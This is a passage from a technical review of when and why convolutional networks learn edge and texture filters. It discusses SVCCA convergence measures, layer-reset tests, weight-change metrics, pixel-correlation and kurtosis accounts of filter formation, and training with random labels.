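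Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in these images included colours and pieces of outline, and that it also filled the background, so it took up more space than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

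They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 98% after smoothing and 76% after shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% after shuffling, so how much a network relies on local shape doesn't depend only on its architecture.

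This evidence weakens the claim of an inherent texture bias, but the two treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' metrics, smoothing left 52% of the texture in the images, while shuffling left only 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than those trained on everyday photographs.

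Neither side's experiments show when texture detectors appear, because all of them used fully trained networks. Repeating the experiments at every checkpoint would show only when the network began to rely on texture, which could happen long after the detectors had formed.

### What the order claim can rest on

The strongest evidence that texture detectors appear after edge detectors is the modulation index in AlexNet. AlexNet's first layer has no texture sensitivity beyond frequency content, and training that layer helps even a random second layer respond to texture. The labels from Network Dissection, the shares of shape and texture in ResNet-50 and the debate about texture bias can't support this order, because none of them distinguishes edge detectors from texture detectors over the course of training.

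Researchers could test whether texture detectors need edge detectors by freezing a random first layer, training the rest of the network and measuring the modulation index in the second layer. If the index still reached about 0.18, texture detectors would not need trained edge filters. To find out which comes first in an ordinary network, they could take closely spaced checkpoints of InceptionV1 and apply an orientation measure and the noise-matched texture test to its third layer, which contains both line and texture detectors.

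## Do shallow layers settle before deep ones?

In most convolutional classifiers that researchers have tracked during training, layers near the input come to resemble their final state sooner than deeper layers. However, the usual measure of this resemblance is biased towards the first layer, and in an extreme case a first layer of random filters scores as finished. A test that puts earlier weights back into a trained network gives nearly the opposite order.

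### Comparing a layer with its final version

The best-known evidence comes from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017). The paper is named after its method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of units by their responses to the same images. To follow a layer through training, the analyst compares the layer at each checkpoint with the same layer at the end of training.

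The method first records each unit's responses to a set of images as a list of numbers. For a convolutional layer, the list holds the unit's output at every position in every image. Two units are alike if their lists rise and fall together, regardless of their weights.

The next step is to describe each layer with fewer numbers. Units in a layer often respond in similar ways, so a few combinations of units account for nearly all the variation in their responses. The method keeps the fewest combinations that together account for 99% of that variation and drops the rest as mostly noise. This seems to lose little information. In a layer with 512 units, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen combinations gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as all the units.

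Finally, the method aligns the two versions. It looks for a weighted sum of the early responses and a weighted sum of the final responses that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one version has no combinations left. The similarity is the average of these correlations:

```
similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k
```

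Suppose a layer has two units whose early outputs, a and b, vary equally and independently. At the end of training, the units output a + b and a − b. No early unit matches a final one, and the correlations between them are 0.71 or −0.71. But the final outputs are exactly the sum and difference of the early ones, so both aligned correlations are 1 and the similarity is 1. This insensitivity to mixing is useful for comparing networks whose units combine the same information differently, but it is a drawback when checking whether a particular unit has become an edge detector.

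### Bottom-up, except at the top

Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10. One had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before its output. The other was a much deeper residual network, in which shortcuts add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. In both networks, layers nearer the input generally reached their final state first, except for the very top layers. A recurrent network trained on text also converged from the bottom up.

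The early settling of the top layers counts against the strict claim that shallow layers always settle before deep ones. The top layers may settle early because the labels largely determine what they have to output. This explanation fits a comparison of two networks trained from different seeds, in which the first and last layers ended up similar but the middle layers differed.

The bottom-up pattern led Raghu and colleagues to propose Freeze Training, which stops training the layers one at a time, from first to last, at evenly spaced points. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop after 10% of the training steps, the second after 20%, and so on. The program no longer has to calculate corrections for the stopped layers. Averaged over ten runs, this method reduced the computation needed for training and improved accuracy on new images.

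Freeze Training works well, but that doesn't prove the first layer had finished learning when it was frozen. Later layers could compensate for a partly trained first layer, as they did for a random one in Chowers and Weiss's frozen-layer experiment.

### Settling without edge detectors

SVCCA measures how similar a layer is to its own final version, regardless of which features that version contains, so a layer frozen at random values scores 1 at every checkpoint. The first layer of Leutenegger's small CIFAR-10 network learned hardly any edge filters, but it could still settle early.

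Edge detectors can also appear well before a layer settles. In Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's greyscale networks, the early ring of edge filters did not last. A similarity curve for their first layer would compare each checkpoint with the final filters, so the score could be low when the ring was present.

The "final state" is the network at the step where training stopped. If the run had continued twice as long, the same checkpoint might have scored lower because the layers would have moved further from it by the end. The measured time at which a layer settles therefore depends partly on the length of the run.

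### A first layer that scores as finished at step 0

The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each covering a 3×3 patch in three colours, or 27 numbers. Before the rectifier, each filter's output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant that doesn't affect correlations. Sixty-four random filters almost certainly span all 27 dimensions, so a weighted combination of their outputs can reproduce any weighted sum of the 27 numbers, including the output of any 3×3 edge filter.

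A patch of two pixels, p and q, shows how this works. Suppose the two random filters compute 2p + q and p + 3q. Neither detects an edge, since both simply respond to brightness. Suppose that after training one unit computes p − q, which is an edge detector, and the other computes p + q. Both trained outputs are combinations of the random ones:

```
p − q = 0.8 × (2p + q) − 0.6 × (p + 3q)
p + q = 0.4 × (2p + q) + 0.2 × (p + 3q)
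```

Without the 99% step, canonical correlation analysis finds these combinations and gives a similarity of 1. The same happens with 64 filters and 27 inputs once the analyst drops the 37 redundant dimensions. The layer's similarity to its final version is therefore 1 at step 0 and stays at 1 throughout training unless the filters stop spanning all 27 dimensions. A first layer could change from random filters to edge detectors without affecting the score.

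The 99% step does not always solve this problem. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually almost equal, so p + q varies far more than p − q. If their variances are 100 and 1, the edge detector accounts for 1/101 of the trained layer's variance, just under 1%, and the method drops it as noise. Only the brightness direction remains in each layer, and the similarity is 0.9998. In larger patches, the random and trained layers can keep different directions, so that the score starts below 1. Raghu and colleagues consider the step critical for studying how layers change during training. Even so, a rising score would show only that the layer has changed which input directions it amplifies most, and edge filters are just one possible cause.

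After the rectifier, the random and trained outputs are no longer exact combinations of each other, so the similarity can fall below 1 there too.

The limiting case applies only to the first layer. VGG-16's second layer also has 64 filters, but each takes 576 inputs (64 channels at nine positions). The filters can span at most 64 of those 576 dimensions, and the random and trained versions will generally span different ones. If the inputs varied equally and independently, the average squared correlation between two unrelated sets of 64 filters would be 64/576, or 0.11. Real inputs are correlated, which raises this figure, but the second layer's correlation can still rise much more during training than the first layer's. The measure could therefore show bottom-up convergence even if both layers were changing at the same pace.

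Correcting for each layer's starting value would help. Suppose a shallow layer's similarity to its final state rises from 0.8 to 0.9 by some checkpoint, while a deep layer's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Both have covered half the distance to 1, although the shallow layer's raw score is much higher. If the shallow layer had started at 1, it would have had no distance to cover, and its progress would be undefined.

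### Why shallow layers might converge faster

In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) found that the shallower layers of a network tend to converge faster than the deeper ones, a pattern they named "layer convergence bias". They also report that shallow layers tend to learn the coarse, low-frequency parts of the task and deep layers the finer parts, which may help explain why edge filters form.

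Many researchers had expected shallow layers to learn more slowly than deep ones. As Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026) note in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, the classic belief was that gradients, which determine how each weight changes, shrink on their way back from the output to the input, so shallow layers receive weaker ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to flatter minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change reduces the error, and it is flat if the error rises slowly around it. Near a flat minimum, the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so it remains a good guide to the following steps, whereas the next step may overshoot near a sharp minimum.

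This explanation has to involve the learning rate, because flatness alone doesn't make training faster. For a single weight w with error c·w²/2, where c is the curvature, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.1c.

| Curvature | Multiplier per step | Distance left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (sharp) | −0.9 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.2 | Almost none |
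| 1 (flat) | 0.9 | 35% |

The sharpest case is slow because the weight keeps jumping past the minimum, and the flattest is slow because the gradient is weak. With a learning rate of 0.01, the multipliers are 0.81, 0.92 and 0.99, so the sharpest case becomes the fastest. A real layer has thousands of weights and noisy gradients, but researchers could test whether flatter minima explain the shallow layers' lead by training with a much smaller learning rate. If so, the lead should shrink or reverse.

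Networks can also train well when the last layer adapts fastest. Zeng and colleagues gave the last layer a higher learning rate than the others so that it could keep adjusting to the slowly changing layers beneath it. In their experiments, this worked at least as well as a single learning rate. Bottom-up convergence may therefore result from common training settings, and good performance doesn't seem to require it.

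### Larger weight changes in later layers

Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, looked at the weights directly. For each layer and epoch, they divided the total change in the weights by the total size of the weights at the previous measurement:

```
relative weight change = Σ |new weight − old weight| / Σ |old weight|
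```

If three weights go from 2, −1 and 1 to 2.2, −1 and 0.8, the sizes of the changes add up to 0.4 and the sizes of the old weights to 4, so the relative change is 10%. Agrawal and colleagues trained three networks on four datasets for 150 epochs, with five seeds each and a constant learning rate within each run. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 categories), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

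| Network | Dataset | Learning rate | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Rises with depth, last two blocks similar |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | Rises through to the last block |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Highest in the third of four blocks |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | Highest in the middle, lowest in early layers |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | Lowest in early layers, middle and late layers closer together |
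| VGG-19 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | Highest in the middle, lowest in late layers |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | Highest in the middle |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Rises with depth |
| AlexNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Rises with depth |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that later layers generally change more than earlier ones. They suggest that easy tasks are the exception because the network doesn't need the full capacity of its last layers. The ResNet-18 and VGG-19 results fit this well, but AlexNet's last layers changed most on MNIST, the easiest dataset. AlexNet's learning rate was also 100 times higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so either the task or the learning rate could explain the difference. *WeightScale*, a follow-up by Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021), extended the measure to very deep networks by grouping layers with similar trends, and again examined how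 task difficulty affects the deeper layers.

The main finding is consistent with faster convergence in shallow layers, because a layer that reaches its final state early changes little afterwards while layers that are still learning continue to change. Agrawal and colleagues interpret their measure this way, assuming that weights that change little over several epochs are close to their optimum.

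That assumption is not always safe, because the measure shows how fast weights are moving, not how far they are from their final values. A weight that alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 changes by about 10% every epoch with no net change over time, while one that grows by 1% every epoch is more than four times as large after 150 epochs. At a constant learning rate, random differences between batches also keep the weights moving after a layer has stopped improving.

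Two layers can even converge at the same pace and have very different relative changes. Suppose the weights in each layer have a total size of 10, and each layer covers half its remaining distance every epoch. If the shallow layer has to move by 1 in total and the deep layer by 10, their relative changes in the first epoch are 5% and 50%. The deep layer changes more only because it has further to go, and both layers are halfway to their final states after that epoch.

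Dividing the change in a layer's weights by their size introduces another difference between layers. Under one common initialisation scheme, the spread of the starting weights is proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs. A first-layer VGG filter has 27 inputs and a late one has 4,608, so the late weights start out about 13 times smaller. The same absolute change would then be about 13 times larger, relative to the weights, in the late layer.

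The only apparent conflict is in VGG-19 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the late layers changed least. This could mean that they converged first, but they may just have had little to learn. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) point out a similar ambiguity in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*. Shallow layers may stop changing early because they have reached their best state or because useful gradients no longer reach them, and researchers have not established which explanation is right.

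### Putting old weights back

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested whether a layer's weights from earlier in training would work in the finished network. They trained networks for 100 epochs and saved a checkpoint before training and after every epoch. They then replaced a single layer of the finished network with its weights from an earlier checkpoint and measured the error without retraining. If the error hardly rose, the layer's weights at that checkpoint were already sufficient.

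In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its random starting weights severely reduced accuracy, while resetting the other layers did little harm. But replacing any layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The particular starting weights therefore mattered, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to them during training.

VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also sensitive in the bottom layers and robust in the top ones. By this test, many deep layers had good enough weights before training and the shallow layers did not, which is the reverse of bottom-up convergence. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread throughout, often at the start of a stage, where the shortcut transforms its input. In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, resetting one of the other blocks to its starting weights raised the error from 34.7%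 to 38.5% on average. In the much deeper ResNet-152, the error rose only from 31.7% to 32.4%.

The VGG result also shows how the reset test differs from canonical correlation analysis. Before the rectifier, canonical correlation analysis gives VGG's random first layer a similarity of 1 to the trained one, because each layer's outputs are weighted sums of the other's. The second layer's weights, however, are fitted to the trained filters in their particular channels. Inserting a 64×64 matrix of mixing weights before the rectifier would exactly recover the trained layer from the reset one, but the reset test doesn't include this step. Canonical correlation analysis can therefore date the first layer's settling far too early, while the reset test can date it too late if the filters are still changing places or mixing with each other.

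If a layer fails the reset test, the rest of the network depends on its trained weights, but the layer may not contain edge detectors. The other layers could have learned to use a random first layer if they had trained with it from the start, as in Chowers and Weiss's experiment.

Each robust deep layer may still have learned something useful that the others could replace when only one was missing. When Zhang and colleagues reset all of these layers together, performance fell sharply in most cases, although they could reset about half the layers together without such a drop if they chose them carefully.

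In some networks, a layer's weights can be sufficient at the start of training, insufficient an epoch later and sufficient again by the end, so there may be no single point at which the layer becomes sufficient. For many layers of ResNet-50 trained with batch normalisation, resetting the weights to their values after the first epoch did more damage than resetting them to their starting values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training made large changes that later training corrected. On CIFAR-10, some layers were indeed further from their starting weights after one epoch than at the end, but the link between distance and damage was not clear on ImageNet.

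The earliest first-layer checkpoint after training starts is at about 400 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, so the test can't show whether the weights became sufficient within the first hundred steps or only near the end of the first epoch.

### Orientation selectivity by layer in a transformer

Mohan and colleagues measured the average orientation selectivity index and the share of selective neurons in layers at different depths of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, at each public training checkpoint. This model is a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions. Because it is neither a convolutional network nor a supervised classifier, it serves only as a comparison case.

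The shallow layers were the most selective, and their selectivity reached its mature level very early in training. The deep layers gradually lost selectivity. Mohan and colleagues see this as consistent with the bottom-up convergence that Raghu and colleagues reported.

The agreement is limited. For orientation, the result supports an early gain in selectivity in shallow layers and a slower loss in deep ones, so the two aren't developing the same detector at different times. Because the deep layers were most selective near the start, it makes little sense to ask when they acquired edge detectors.

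A layer that loses selective neurons can still carry information about orientation. In a separate analysis of fully trained transformers, Mohan and colleagues used a linear formula to predict a grating's orientation from a layer's combined activity. The formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in every layer they tested, including layers whose activity was no longer organised mainly by orientation.

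The study followed the checkpoints of a single network, so it can't show whether the timing is the same across seeds. Its analysis across checkpoints also covers only neurons inside the transformer's blocks. It does not test the learned filters that convert each patch of the image into a list of numbers before the first block. Those filters are the closest counterpart to a first convolutional layer.

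Mohan and colleagues propose using orientation selectivity to decide when a layer can stop training, but they have not tested whether stopping it then preserves performance. The closest existing comparison for convolutional classifiers is the ring test on small CIFAR-10 networks. By one criterion, the second layer of those networks became organised thousands of steps before the first. Measuring orientation selectivity in every layer of a VGG network, at closely spaced checkpoints and with several seeds, would show whether the shallow layers of a classifier acquire edge detectors first.

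## Why does training turn random filters into edge filters?

Every update to a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of patches from the training images, so patterns that are common in the images tend to appear in the filters. This may be almost enough to produce edge filters on a 3×3 grid. Larger filters need something more to form edges, because correlations between pixels don't favour patterns confined to one spot. Several theories describe parts of the process, but none gives the training step at which an ordinary classifier acquires its edge filters.

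### How image patches get into a filter

At position j, a first-layer filter with weights w turns the patch of pixels beneath it, pⱼ, into an output sⱼ. Let L be the loss, the error that training lowers, and let δⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes as sⱼ increases. Since each weight affects sⱼ in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, the gradient and the update are:

```
sⱼ = w · pⱼ
gradient of L = Σ δⱼ pⱼ
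new w = old w − η Σ δⱼ pⱼ
```

The sum runs over every position in every image of the batch, and η is the learning rate. With 128 CIFAR-10 images per batch and a filter that moves one pixel at a time, about 131,000 patches contribute to each update.

Suppose a filter is applied to two three-pixel patches, (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and a higher output would lower the loss for the first (δ = −1) and raise it for the second (δ = 1). The patches multiplied by their δ values sum to (−10, 0, 10), so with a learning rate of 0.01 the filter changes by (0.1, 0, −0.1), which is an edge pattern. If δ were −1 for both patches, the filter would change by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and become more sensitive to overall brightness.

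The later layers affect the update only through δ, a single number per position. They determine how much of each patch goes into the filter and with which sign, but the patterns come from the images. With plain gradient descent, a trained filter is therefore its random starting values plus a weighted sum of patches. Weight decay gradually shrinks the random part. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates are not exact weighted sums of patches.

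Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Scratching the Surface*, use the simplicity of these updates to infer properties of the training data from the first-layer filters. They argue that updates become more complex in deeper layers, but that first-layer updates can be simple enough for the sharpness, noise and colour distribution of the images to show up prominently. They justify this mathematically and demonstrate the effect in several standard convolutional networks and datasets.

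The formula shows how each property could arise. A sum of blurred patches contains no fine detail, grainy patches can add grain, and patches with a strong colour cast change the weights in the three colour channels by different amounts. But a filter can be grainy even if the images aren't noisy. If the images contain almost no fine detail, training barely changes the fine detail in the random starting weights, so it can remain visible in the finished filter.

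### What correlations between pixels can explain

Patches of photographs vary much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. An update is a sum of patches, so at first it mostly contains coarse patterns.

Chowers and Weiss worked out what follows for a linear network with one layer of filters, whose outputs the network simply averages and adds up. They assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with the strength of any single pattern in the patches. If λ is the typical strength of a pattern in the patches, the filters' sensitivity to it after t steps is proportional to:

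```
(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ
```

With a learning rate of 0.005, three patterns of different strengths develop as follows:

| Pattern | λ | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Intermediate | 3 | 0.015 | 0.123 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |

The filters are most sensitive to coarse patterns at first, then to intermediate ones, then to fine ones. In the long run, their sensitivity to a pattern is proportional to 1/λ, so they amplify weak patterns until all patterns are equally strong in the output. This is called whitening.

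Real classifiers stop partway, with first layers that are most sensitive to intermediate detail, like the filters in the table after ten steps. The formula had a correlation of 0.94 with the energy profiles of trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet, compared with 0.10 for random filters. Trained first layers also remove some of the correlation between distant positions. For pixels ten apart, this correlation was above 0.5 in the original images, almost the same after random filters, and around 0.2 after trained ones.

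The formula fits well, but the linear network it comes from can't produce a set of different edge detectors. Every filter in that network receives the same update at every step, so all the filters learn the same pattern on top of their own random starts. A real first layer has edges at many orientations because the later layers send different error signals to different filters. The theory therefore explains how much coarse and fine detail the layer picks up, but not how the layer divides that detail among its filters.

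On very small filters, correlations between pixels can go further than this suggests. Take three pixels in a row, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between the two ends. The principal components are then:

| Component | Weights | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Roughly 1, 1, 1 | 91% |
| Edge | 1, 0, −1 | 7% |
| Line | Roughly 1, −2, 1 | 2% |

The strongest pattern after overall brightness is an edge. On a 3×3 grid, the two gradients that span the primary circle are tied for second strongest, so correlations between pixels may explain much of the ring in small CIFAR-10 networks. Edges also vary about three times as much as lines in this example, so they should develop first according to the formula.

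The tendency to learn coarse patterns first is different from the tendency to learn low-frequency functions first. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) showed that the time a network needs to learn a wave grows roughly with the square of the wave's frequency, and confirmed this in both shallow and deep networks. Frequency here means how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the stripes in a filter are. A classifier could use very fine stripes to compute a function that changes slowly, so this result doesn't show that coarse filters form first.

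### Why larger filters need more than correlations

AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11×11 pixels, and many are Gabor patterns that occupy only part of that area. Correlations between pixels can't easily explain this. In photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on how far apart they are, so the correlations are about the same in every part of a patch. This is why the principal components of larger patches are waves that fill the whole patch.

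An edge occurs where the phases of many gratings line up. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend only on the strength of each grating, so they are the same whether or not the phases line up. Higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at a time, can also depend on this alignment.

These statistics can affect the update through δ. A rectifier makes δ zero wherever a unit is off, so only patches that already activate a filter can change it. Each patch's weight in the sum therefore depends on the patch itself, so the sum reflects more than correlations between pairs of pixels.

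Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether higher-order structure makes filters local. They used a fully connected network, in which every hidden unit receives input from the entire image, so it is a comparison case here. The synthetic 28×28-pixel images were either smooth random patterns or the same patterns with sharpened boundaries. The network had to tell images with fine patches from images with coarse ones.

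When the images had sharp boundaries, about half of the 100 hidden units developed weights concentrated in one small region, and the others developed wave-like weights. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on blurry control images with the same correlations between pixels but no higher-order structure. No unit developed weights concentrated in one region, although accuracy was only slightly lower.

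They also followed localisation during training, using the inverse participation ratio:

```
IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²
```

The ratio is 1 if a single weight is non-zero, and 1/784 if all 784 weights are the same size. The ratio rose for the local units and stayed near zero for all units trained on the control images. In a smaller network with 400 inputs, a theory that used only correlations predicted the error accurately until around 40,000 single-image updates. The theory began to fail just as the weights became local, because the network had first learned from correlations and was now learning from higher-order structure.

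In a simplified model with one unit, the update has one term for correlations and another for fourth-order structure. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, the unit never became local, which suggests that fourth-order structure causes localisation. The experiment explains localisation better than it explains edge filters, because a local patch of positive weights is a blob with no orientation. Three years later, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt still considered it an open problem to find synthetic images that produce filters that are both local and oriented (*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, 2025).

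### Non-Gaussian outputs and the first ImageNet epoch

Ricci and colleagues compared first-layer filters with those found by independent component analysis (ICA), a method that finds the filters whose outputs differ most from a bell curve. When applied to ImageNet patches, ICA produces Gabor-like filters without any labels or later layers. This works because an edge filter barely responds to most patches and responds strongly to a few.

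One way to measure this is excess kurtosis. For an output s with an average of zero, it is:

```
excess kurtosis = average of s⁴ / (average of s²)² − 3
```

A bell curve scores 0, while an output that is zero for nine patches in ten and the same distance above or below zero for the rest scores 7.

Ricci and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet and saved the first-layer weights at 50 logarithmically spaced points. In all three networks, average kurtosis was close to zero early on, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during the rise and sharpened over the rest of training. The filters had therefore taken shape after about one epoch, the point shown in Zeiler and Fergus's first picture.

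This is the best available evidence on when edge filters form in large ImageNet classifiers, but the curve measures how heavy-tailed the filters' outputs are, not whether the filters detect edges. Any filter whose weights sum to zero gives almost no output on a clear sky and large outputs on foliage, which raises the kurtosis even if the filter doesn't detect edges. Part of the increase could therefore come from filters losing their response to overall brightness. Subtracting each untrained filter's mean weight and recalculating the kurtosis of its outputs would show how large this part is.

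In a separate measurement, Ricci and colleagues whitened the patches so that overall brightness no longer dominated, then compared Gabor filters found by ICA with random filters. The Gabor filters' outputs had a clearly higher average fourth power, although the estimates changed with patch size. Their outputs were therefore more heavy-tailed than those of random filters, which suggests that brightness isn't the whole explanation. The AlexNet snapshots, in which the stripes are visible, also support this interpretation.

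### Does the theory of low-degree filtering predict the order of layers?

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a theory of which features each layer learns from labelled data. For two classes, with labels y adjusted to average zero, the method scores a pattern v by:

```
score = | average of y (v · z)² |
```

Here z is the layer's input, which is a patch of pixels for the first layer. A pattern scores highly if its squared response differs between the classes. If vehicles contain stronger vertical edges than animals, for example, a vertical edge filter gets a high score whichever side of the edge is darker. The method keeps the best-scoring patterns, passes random mixtures of them through a non-linear function, and repeats the process with the result as the next layer's input.

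When Dandi and colleagues applied this calculation to colour images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, the first pattern was sensitive to colour, and local contrast and edge-like patterns followed. The calculation did not use backpropagation, the procedure that sends error signals from the output back through the layers, so edge filters can arise without feedback from deeper layers. Because the method still uses the labels, and correlations between pixels in small patches already favour gradient patterns, repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the pixel correlations.

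The theory assumes that layers learn strictly from first to last. Its derivation trains one layer at a time and holds the others fixed. The initial weights are very small, and each layer's are much smaller than the previous layer's, so later layers barely influence earlier ones. The derivation covers only a short period of training.

These assumptions do not hold in ordinary training, which updates all the layers together. Standard initialisation also makes the weights large enough for signals to pass through the whole network, and training continues far beyond the short period in which the approximation holds.

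Dandi and colleagues compared training one layer at a time with training all layers together, using a four-layer fully connected network and averaging over eight random starts. They measured how closely each layer's features matched the theory's predictions, relative to the match at the start. When they trained one layer at a time, each layer's match rose during its own turn. When they trained all the layers together for 200 steps, this clean sequence disappeared. The theory may still identify which features appear early in ordinary training, but it isn't independent evidence that shallow layers learn before deep ones.

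### Are labels needed?

Training needs an error signal, but that signal can come from meaningless labels. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11 with random labels, which it could fit only by memorising the images. The resulting energy profiles had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the dataset, with those of networks trained on the true labels, and at most 0.14 with the starting profiles.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proved that during training on random labels, the principal components of a network's weights line up with those of the data. Networks trained this way then learned new tasks faster than networks starting from scratch, and the size of the weights did not fully explain this advantage. In some cases, later layers became so specialised to the random labels that the advantage could disappear.

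Training with random labels still produces edge filters because the error signal multiplies real image patches. Labels can affect the filters, however, if they are closely tied to particular patterns. Chowers and Weiss sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by how strongly they contained one principal component. When they trained one network on these classes and another on random labels, the correlation between the two networks' energy profiles dropped to around zero. For ordinary categories such as cats and trucks, they found almost no correlation between the label and the strength of any single component, which explains why true and random labels usually lead to similar profiles.

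These experiments measured frequency profiles and principal components, not edge detectors. ICA provides more direct evidence that edge detectors can form without labels, as does a comparison case that uses neither a convolutional network nor photographs. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small vision transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. The networks learned to give similar outputs for images within the same 300 milliseconds and different outputs for images further apart in time.

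Pandey and colleagues then tested the networks with lines at ten orientations. They checked whether a layer's responses to two lines became less alike as the angle between the lines increased, which is what orientation tuning should produce. Untrained transformers did not show this pattern in any layer. After training, it appeared in the early layers, and it was clearer in networks that were trained on more images, up to 160,000.

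The result shows that these transformers need neither labels nor natural photographs to become sensitive to orientation. It is less informative about when the sensitivity appeared, because the comparison used finished networks trained on different amounts of data. It also doesn't directly apply to convolutional classifiers. Pandey and colleagues chose transformers partly because untrained convolutional networks already represent oriented edges.

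Training without labels doesn't always produce edge filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet to predict categories formed by grouping the network's own outputs. On ordinary colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour. The filters acted like edge detectors when the network was trained on Sobel-filtered images instead, but the Sobel filter had already extracted the edges. The learned filters therefore depend on the training task as well as the images, because the task affects how much each patch contributes to them.

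### Does a classifier need edge filters?

In Chowers and Weiss's frozen-layer experiment, deep VGG networks did no worse with a random first layer than with edge filters. This suggests that good classification in these networks doesn't depend on edge filters, so it can't explain why the filters form. Shallower networks did do worse with a random first layer, probably because they have fewer later layers to make up for it.

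Other researchers have fixed the spatial filters throughout the network. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper showed that networks can classify images well by learning only how to combine the outputs of fixed random filters, especially with many channels. Several layers can even share the same random filters.

The paper itself replaces every spatial filter in ResNet-18 with one of 16 fixed edge filters, leaving the network to learn how to combine their outputs. The new network, PFNet18, has only 13% as many parameters. The table shows average test accuracy over five seeds:

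| Dataset | Fixed edge filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Edge filters also worked better than fixed random ones, so they are useful even if they aren't essential. Their advantage over learned filters is harder to interpret. Caltech101 and Flowers102 had only about 20 training images per category, and a network with fewer parameters may be less prone to memorising them. However, learned filters did better on the bird dataset, which was also small.

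The experiment provides little evidence about the first layer in particular. PFNet18's first layer applies all 16 filters to each colour channel and then learns how to mix the results. These mixtures can form any 3×3 pattern whose weights sum to zero, so the layer isn't limited to edges. The restriction matters more in later layers, where each input channel gets only one filter.

To test whether networks need sharp edges at a particular time in training, Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained them on blurred CIFAR-10 images and later switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 epochs, accuracy never fully recovered. According to the gradient formula, first-layer filters trained on blurred patches should lack fine detail, which could explain some of the damage. But the deeper layers had also adapted to blurred images, and Chowers and Weiss's results suggest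 that deeper layers can compensate for a poor first layer. The lasting damage may therefore be mainly in the deeper layers, so we can't use the 40 to 60 epoch figure to determine when edge filters form.

### Which explanations predict a date?

Most of the explanations say more about the finished filters than about when they form:

| Explanation | Filters it predicts | Timing it predicts |
|---|---|---|
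| Pixel correlations (Chowers and Weiss) | The layer's mix of coarse and fine detail | Coarse patterns before fine ones |
| Alignment under random labels (Maennel and colleagues) | Filters with the same principal components as the data | None |
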